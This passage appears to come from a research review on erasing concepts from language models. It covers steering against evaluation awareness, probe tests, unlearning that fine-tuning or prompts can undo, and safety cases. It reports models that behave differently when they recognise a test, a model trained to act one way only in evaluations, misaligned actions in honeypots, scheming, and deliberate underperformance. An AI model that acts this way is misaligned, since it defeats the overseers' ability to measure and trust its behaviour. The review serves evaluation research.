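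The researchers also tested whether the steering direction could predict, from activations before the model began reasoning, whether the marker would appear. On WildChat, its AUROC was 0.477, slightly worse than chance, even though steering along the same direction had cut the marker's frequency from 14.8 to 0.9 per cent. A direction can therefore control an output without being the one along which the model normally encodes the concept. A steering vector's effect on behaviour does not validate it as a measure of evaluation awareness, and a drop in activity along that vector would not show that the concept was gone.

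Other methods did only somewhat better. Donnelly and colleagues tested ten linear probes, a method that translates activations into likely words, and a model trained to answer questions about activations. The best version of each had a median AUROC of 0.661, 0.717 and 0.632, respectively, across four sets of prompts. The researchers built them all on the original model, so none was trained on the marker labels, and their failures do not show that the information was absent. Repeated runs on the same prompt usually gave the same label, so the prompt largely determined whether the marker appeared. Training new probes on the marker, before and after steering, would test suppression more directly.

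The marker rarely appears in the scenarios where safety evaluators would most like to use it. On scenarios similar to those Anthropic uses to test for blackmail and sabotage, it appeared in 0.2 per cent of responses, and in only 0.4 per cent when the instructions said the model was being evaluated. It tracks signs of an exam question, such as a fixed answer format, rather than suspicion about why someone is making a request. The steering results therefore may not apply to the kind of recognition Anthropic tried to inhibit in Claude.

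### What partial suppression can tell evaluators

Evaluators can reasonably inhibit a model's recognition of tests even if most of that recognition remains. If the model misbehaves when its recognition is weakened, and controls make it unlikely that the misbehaviour is a side effect, the original test overstated the model's safety. Evaluators also get examples of what the model might do. Donnelly and colleagues describe an earlier model that other researchers trained to add type annotations to its code only during evaluations. Steering it toward deployment reduced this behaviour, so the method can reveal at least some differences between how a model behaves in tests and in use.

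A small effect, or none, is harder to interpret. Suppose a model behaves well whenever it puts the probability of a test above 20 per cent. If inhibition lowers that probability from 90 to 40 per cent, the model may stop mentioning tests but will still behave well. Anthropic's comparison with older models has the same weakness. Claude Sonnet 4.5 took misaligned actions in at most 8 to 9 per cent of honeypots after inhibition, compared with about 11 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4 without inhibition, but its rate might have been higher with complete suppression. Inhibition might have raised Claude Sonnet 4's rate too, so the direction of the error is unclear.

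Measuring behaviour at several suppression strengths would help show whether any remaining recognition of the test still affects it. If misaligned actions are still increasing at the highest strength that leaves the output coherent, stronger suppression would probably reveal more. If they level off while recognition, as measured by newly trained probes and other methods, keeps falling, the remaining recognition is less likely to matter.

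The change peralice measured in Fable 5.2 could serve as a positive control. One line about a benchmark lowered the cheating rate from 34 to 7 per cent, so successful inhibition should bring the rate with that line back up towards 34. A rise to 25 per cent, for example, would restore 18 of the 27 points, or two thirds. The evaluators should also inhibit the model on prompts without the line. If cheating rises as much there, they can't attribute the increase to suppressing the information in the line.

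## What a passed erasure test supports in a safety claim

Even if an eraser suppresses a concept more thoroughly than Anthropic's inhibition did and passes every test its evaluators run, they still have to decide what to claim about the model. A test can fully support the claim that no linear classifier can read the concept from layer 12 and have almost no bearing on whether the model can help someone build a weapon.

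### Six claims, from weakest to strongest

The table lists six claims a developer might make about an erased concept, roughly in order of strength. A "reader" is anything that extracts the concept from activations, such as a probe or a later layer.

| Claim | Test | Access needed | What a pass bounds | What would refute the claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No linear reader finds the concept in this layer | New linear probe on held-out data | Activations of both models on labelled inputs | Leakage to this kind of probe, for this layer, population and sample size | A linear probe reliably above or below chance on new data |
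| No tested reader finds it there | Several families of nonlinear probe, checked with planted signals | The same, with more data | Leakage to those families, down to the weakest planted signal they detected | Success by any of these probes on a new sample |
| The model does not use it on this task | Pairs of inputs that differ only in the concept | Outputs, plus a model known to use the concept | How often the concept changes the output on inputs like these | Swapping the concept changes outputs more often than an irrelevant edit |
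| Prompts do not bring it out | Direct questions, rewordings, translations, automated prompt search | Outputs for many queries, and gradients for some searches | The success rate of prompts like those sampled, and of this search at this budget | One prompt that reliably brings it out |
| The weights do not hold it | Training on some erased facts and scoring others | Weights of both models, or a way to fine-tune them | What these training runs can recover | More recovery than in a model that never learned the facts |
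| It cannot be acquired again | None | Not applicable | Nothing beyond the cost of the routes someone tried | Any successful relearning, from any data |

No erasure test supports the last claim, because that claim is about what the model could learn later. A network with random weights has no knowledge of biology, yet training can teach it the subject. Similarly, an edited model that can still learn from ordinary text can relearn the erased material if someone trains it on that material, and a user can also supply the material in a prompt.

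Some abilities may return without any new data. *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Barez, Fu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes knowledge, such as a single fact, from capabilities, which arise when a model combines many facts and skills. A model that has lost its knowledge of security exploits might still construct one from basic programming concepts. Preventing this would require removing that harmless knowledge too, which would make the model much less useful. A tester can measure how many examples, training steps or hours it takes to bring an ability back, but cannot show that the ability will never return.

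### Passing one test does not imply passing another

A network can pass one erasure test and fail another, so passing the first is not a reason to skip the second. Each row of the next table gives a case where the first test does not detect the concept but the second does. The cases that begin with "if" are constructed examples.

| Finds nothing | Finds the concept | Case |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | Nonlinear probe | After LEACE, He and colleagues found linear probes close to chance on celebrity photographs, while small neural networks had average AUROCs of at least 0.863. |
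| Linear probe | Behavioural test | Jiang's small Mamba network kept solving its task after erasure had lowered a new linear probe for the answer to 51.4 per cent. |
| Linear probe | Fine-tuning recovery | Probes do poorly on models edited with RMU, but Deeb and Roger restored at least 88 per cent of the original accuracy on pretrained facts by training such models on other facts. |
| Nonlinear probe | Linear probe | If h is 1 with the concept and −1 without it, a probe that receives only h² finds nothing, while a linear probe is always right. |
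| Nonlinear probe | Behavioural test | If one position holds a coin flip A and another holds A XOR Z, every probe of a single position fails, but later layers can combine the two and output Z. |
| Nonlinear probe | Fine-tuning recovery | If an edit multiplies every stored answer by a weight of zero, no probe after that step finds an answer, but training on some facts raises the weight and restores the others. |
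| Behavioural test | Linear probe | BERT predicted words just as well without its last layer's information about where phrases start, which a linear probe could read with 85.1 per cent accuracy. |
| Behavioural test | Nonlinear probe | Samanta and colleagues trained a toy network to stop reporting a feature, but flexible predictors could still detect it in the compressed layer. |
| Behavioural test | Fine-tuning recovery | Against representation rerouting, Che and colleagues gained two points on hazardous biology with their best prompt attack and more than 30 with fine-tuning. |
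| Fine-tuning recovery | Linear probe | If a model never learned someone's year of birth but the prompt states it, a linear probe can read the year from the representation of that word. |
| Fine-tuning recovery | Nonlinear probe | If an edit blocks further training but leaves a fact in a layer as the product of two entries, recovery training fails and a nonlinear probe succeeds. |
| Fine-tuning recovery | Behavioural test | The filtered models of O'Brien and colleagues resisted fine-tuning but could use hazardous information from their prompts. |

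The fourth implication holds if the nonlinear family includes every linear probe and training finds the best probe in the family. Evaluators can't assume the second condition, because neural probes have scored at chance on representations from which a support vector machine could still predict the concept.

### The argument from a passed test to a safe model

To get from "the model passed the test" to "the model is safe in this respect", a developer needs five more premises:

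1. The labels capture the concept that matters.
2. The test data match what the model will meet in deployment.
3. The readers or attacks in the test cover the real threat.
4. The search was strong enough to find the concept if it was there.
5. The harm needs this concept.

Each of the five premises needs its own evidence, and moderate doubts about all of them add up. If a developer is 90 per cent confident in each premise, the probability that all five hold is 59 per cent when the premises are independent, and could be as low as 50 per cent when they are not.

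Hazardous knowledge and deception make useful test cases because the labels are much clearer for the first than for the second.

### Do the labels and data fit?

A multiple-choice question about a pathogen has one correct option, so two testers will score a model's answer the same way, but they may disagree about which facts are hazardous. Barez and colleagues point out that cybersecurity professionals need the same detailed information about vulnerabilities that attackers want. Multiple-choice questions also test facts better than abilities, so a model could fail every question and still help someone plan an experiment.

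People disagree about what counts as deception. A labeller has to decide whether to include true but misleading statements, omissions of important facts, and lies a model tells while playing a liar in a story. Suppose the tester collects examples by instructing a model to lie. An eraser fitted to those examples might remove the difference between following that instruction and answering normally. A probe would then score at chance on the tester's labels, even if another probe, trained on misleading omissions, could still identify every such omission.

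Random labelling errors also hide leakage. If a share e of the labels in a balanced test set is wrong, and the errors are unrelated to the representation, then

measured leakage = (1 − 2e) × true leakage

When 20 per cent of the labels are wrong at random, a true leakage of 10 percentage points is measured as 6. If a test shows that measured leakage is at most 1 point, true leakage could therefore be as high as about 1.7 points. This correction doesn't work when the labels consistently leave out one kind of deception, because the errors then depend on what the labellers chose to count.

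The second premise can fail even when the labels are right. Yang and Yeung (2026), in *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration*, taught small language models made-up facts and then applied several unlearning methods. For comparison, they repeated the training without the facts to be forgotten. A common evaluation checks whether an unlearned model's predictions match those of the retrained model on the wordings used in training. Yang and Yeung took models that did well on this check and tested them on new paraphrases of the same facts. The models' average loss on the forgotten facts was 2.82 nats lower than expected of a model that had never learned them. This corresponds to a probability about 17 times as high, so the models still held a lot of the knowledge.

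Users also give models more context than a typical test question does. *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (2026) describes tests that put related passages and answered questions before the target question. In the most extreme version, the answered questions include others from the same test set. This simulates someone who already knows part of a hazardous subject and wants the model to fill in the rest.

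Matching test data to deployment is harder for deception. Deception that a tester requests may differ from deception that arises while a model pursues its own goal, and a model that recognises the test may be honest only during the test.

### Does the test cover the threat, and was the search strong enough?

When the erased concept is hazardous knowledge, the concern is that a person could recover it, so the right test depends on that person's access to the model. Prompt attacks are relevant for someone who can only send messages, and fine-tuning is relevant for anyone who has the weights. Developers have not always matched their tests to the access they give. Che and colleagues note that Meta released the weights of Llama 2 and Llama 3 after safety testing that reportedly did not include tampering attacks such as fine-tuning.

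For a safety claim about deception, whether later layers can still use the concept matters more than an outsider's failure to read it from one layer. Supporting such a claim therefore requires probing those later layers and testing the model's behaviour.

Yang and Yeung show that a test's result can depend heavily on the kind of access it uses. They took models that still knew the facts and subtracted 10 from the scores these models gave to the words of the supposedly forgotten answers. This hid the answers but left the knowledge intact, and the altered model passed every test that relied only on its outputs in 12 of 45 combinations of model and random seed. Fine-tuning would have exposed it immediately. Another altered model sent any question naming a supposedly forgotten subject to a copy that had never learned the facts, and it passed the main output test in 10 of the 45 combinations.

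A finite set of questions cannot certify removal for every possible model, because a model could answer like an untrained one on each question in the test and like the original on all others. Yang and Yeung therefore limit their results to unlearned models that nobody designed to beat the test.

Even with the right kind of attack, the search may have been too weak. Che and colleagues explain that the worst behaviour an evaluator finds is only a lower bound on the worst the model can produce. Nobody can try every input, because there are far more possible strings of 20 tokens than particles in the known universe.

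A failed attack therefore supports at most a bound for a stated budget. Suppose a tester makes n independent attempts of one kind and all of them fail. At 95 per cent confidence, the probability that an attacker succeeds at least once in m further attempts of the same kind is at most

1 − 0.05^{m/n}

If a tester fails to recover the concept in 1,000 attempts, the 95 per cent upper confidence limit on an attacker's chance of recovering it at least once is 3 per cent with 10 attempts, 26 per cent with 100 and 95 per cent with 1,000. The test is therefore reassuring only about attackers who try much less often than the tester did. It provides no bound for a different kind of attack, or for an attacker who learns from each failure.

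For fine-tuning, the budget includes the training data, the number of steps and the range of settings. A passed test can support a claim such as "no run of up to 5,000 steps on this data, with these settings, raised accuracy above 30 per cent". Testers can allow for better attackers by using a larger budget than those attackers are likely to have. Che and colleagues compare this to designing buildings for several times the load they will carry.

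A test can also use too few facts to fail any model. Yang and Yeung's main output test compares a model's losses on forgotten facts with its losses on similar facts it never learned. With four facts of each kind, there are 70 ways to divide the ranks between the two groups, so the smallest possible p-value is 1/70, or about 0.014. Yang and Yeung needed a p-value of 0.0025 or less to reject any of 20 candidate models after correcting for multiple tests, so this version of the test rejected none of 820 candidates, however much they remembered. With 16 comparison facts, the smallest possible p-value was 1/4,845, and the test rejected 498.

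Passing this stronger test still meant only that the model had not been shown to retain the facts. Of the 322 candidates that passed, 28 per cent were statistically equivalent to models that had never learned the facts, within the variation between repeated training runs.

A test can also be too strict. With fixed thresholds for forgetting, retained knowledge and damage from relearning, even the model retrained without the facts passed in only 1 of 45 cases. Testers should therefore apply the same criteria to a model that never learned the material, if they can obtain one, because the criteria are wrong if that model fails.

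### Does the harm need the concept?

The last premise is about the world outside the model, so no test of the eraser can support it. The closest published example for deception concerns scheming, in which an AI system covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend. In 2025, Google DeepMind argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, on the assumption that a misaligned model would need both basic situational awareness and the stealth of a top human expert to do so.

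*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett et al., 2026) gives examples of severe harm that required no stealth. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In August 2012, a faulty program at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million. Both errors needed only access to an important system and a failure of ordinary controls.

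These accidents show that one accepted change can cause great damage before anyone reacts, though not that a model deliberately causing harm could escape notice for long. A model with no concept of deception could still make such a change by mistake, or openly follow a harmful instruction. Successful erasure would therefore rule out only harm that depends on deceiving someone.

For hazardous knowledge, the link to harm is more direct but still incomplete. An attacker may get the erased fact from a textbook and use the model for the remaining steps, such as planning or troubleshooting. Barez and colleagues warn that a model without one chemical synthesis might find another route to a harmful substance. A passed test therefore supports only the claim that the model itself will not supply certain knowledge under the tested conditions.

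### Inability arguments in safety cases

Developers can set out such premises in a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three kinds of argument. An inability argument is that the system cannot do something harmful even without safeguards. A control argument is that safeguards will prevent the harm, and a trustworthiness argument is that the system could do the harmful thing but consistently won't.

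By this definition, an eraser that edits activations while the model runs is a safeguard, because anyone with the weights can switch it off, so it belongs in a control argument. A change to the weights could support an inability argument, but only if attempts to recover the knowledge fail.

The template of Goemans and colleagues concerns cyberattacks and has three main steps:

1. Divide the overall risk into specific cases, each with an attacker, a method and a target. One example is a person without technical training who uses the system to find weaknesses in critical infrastructure.
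2. Choose proxy tasks that indicate whether the system could help in that case, such as exercises in finding vulnerabilities in software.
3. Measure performance and show that the system does not raise the untrained person to the level of a cybersecurity apprentice.

Each step depends on further claims, such as that the proxy tasks resemble real attacks. The template also lists "defeaters", specific reasons why a claim might be false. One is that evaluators may have failed to bring out the system's full ability, because they used poor prompts or the system deliberately underperformed. Another is that a government may have better fine-tuning data than the evaluators. Goemans and colleagues suggest setting more cautious thresholds to allow for this.

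Evidence from erasure would fit mostly in the third step. A low score after unlearning supports the claim that the edited model cannot do the proxy task. A recovery test then addresses the objection that the model still has the ability and the evaluators failed to elicit it. The standard inability argument in *Safety Cases* (2024) requires this test, since the system must fail the proxy tasks even after fine-tuning on them. The model must also stay incapable as it learns, or as people modify it, during deployment.

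Most current weight edits fail this standard because brief fine-tuning undoes them. Models trained on filtered data are better candidates, but only up to the amount of fine-tuning that researchers have tested.

*Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024) notes that an inability argument could in theory rest on an understanding of the system, although in practice developers use capability tests. Probes could supplement these tests. If a model fails a task and probes cannot find the necessary knowledge in any layer, the failure is less likely to be a refusal. Probes can't replace the task, because the model may solve it in a way they were not designed to detect.

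Barrett and colleagues say a reviewer of such evidence should ask separately whether the tasks are good proxies, whether the model clearly did badly on them, and whether this result transfers to deployment. They found moderate support for DeepMind's claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked expert stealth on the tasks, but only weak support for the claim that it lacked this ability in deployment. They add that developers are working to improve some of the abilities behind stealth and situational awareness because those abilities make products more useful. A safety case therefore needs to state what would make it invalid. For an erased concept, that would include further training, new tools and any new successful attack.

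*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) predicted that early safety cases would mostly argue that a model is unable to cause harm, and that later ones mostly would not. This argument is harder to make for more capable models. Erasure is attractive because it might restore the argument for one dangerous subject while leaving the model capable elsewhere.

### The case for suppression that only raises the cost

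Developers can also argue that suppression is worthwhile even if the knowledge remains. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, consider an assistant that could help with a large-scale attack if it had no safeguards, so its developer cannot make an inability argument. They propose measuring how much time the safeguards add for an attacker.

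Members of a red team, people paid to get past the safeguards, work through a set of harmful requests. The developer records how many requests each person gets the assistant to fulfil over time, and adds the time it would take to replace banned accounts. A risk model combines these measurements with estimates of how long an attack takes and how much time a novice is willing to spend. The developer compares the resulting risk with the risk if nobody could use the assistant.

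For example, suppose the assistant would save a novice 30 days of work. If getting past the suppression takes 40 days, the novice is better off without the assistant, so suppression could prevent misuse without removing any knowledge. If it takes two days, the novice still saves 28.

This argument is much stronger for a model that people can reach only through the developer's service. The developer can ban accounts, watch for new attacks and fix weaknesses it finds. Clymer and colleagues include these responses in their safety case and assume, for illustration, that a fix takes up to a month. When the weights are public, the first person to undo the suppression can share the resulting model. Others then need only download it, and the developer cannot withdraw the copies.

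### False confidence

On the other hand, a passed test could make people less careful. A developer who takes a chance-level score on direct questions as proof of removal might drop other safeguards or publish the weights. *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* warns that standard benchmarks may greatly overestimate success, because a method can make direct answers less likely while leaving the knowledge accessible through indirect questions. In *Position*, Yoon and colleagues list simple prompt changes that have recovered supposedly forgotten content.

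*Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion by examining a network's internal representations, where recoverable traces can remain after the model passes tests of its outputs. It recommends comparing the edited model's representations with those of a retrained model and checking whether the remaining differences are random or follow a pattern. Shankar and colleagues conclude that current benchmarks can show when unlearning has failed but cannot certify that it has succeeded.

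Successfully removing knowledge can create risks. Barez and colleagues point out that a model without detailed knowledge of security vulnerabilities may fail to recognise and avoid them in new situations. An evaluator who checks only that the knowledge is gone would miss this risk.

Neither worry refutes the case for making attacks harder. But that case requires measuring how hard the attacks are, and a test that only shows the model failing to answer doesn't measure this. Evaluators can reduce the risk of false confidence by reporting how much effort the attack was allowed alongside the result, and by allowing a third outcome besides pass and fail. When Yang and Yeung set their thresholds relative to the retrained model, their procedure certified at least one candidate in 15 of 45 cases and returned "uncertified" in the other 30.
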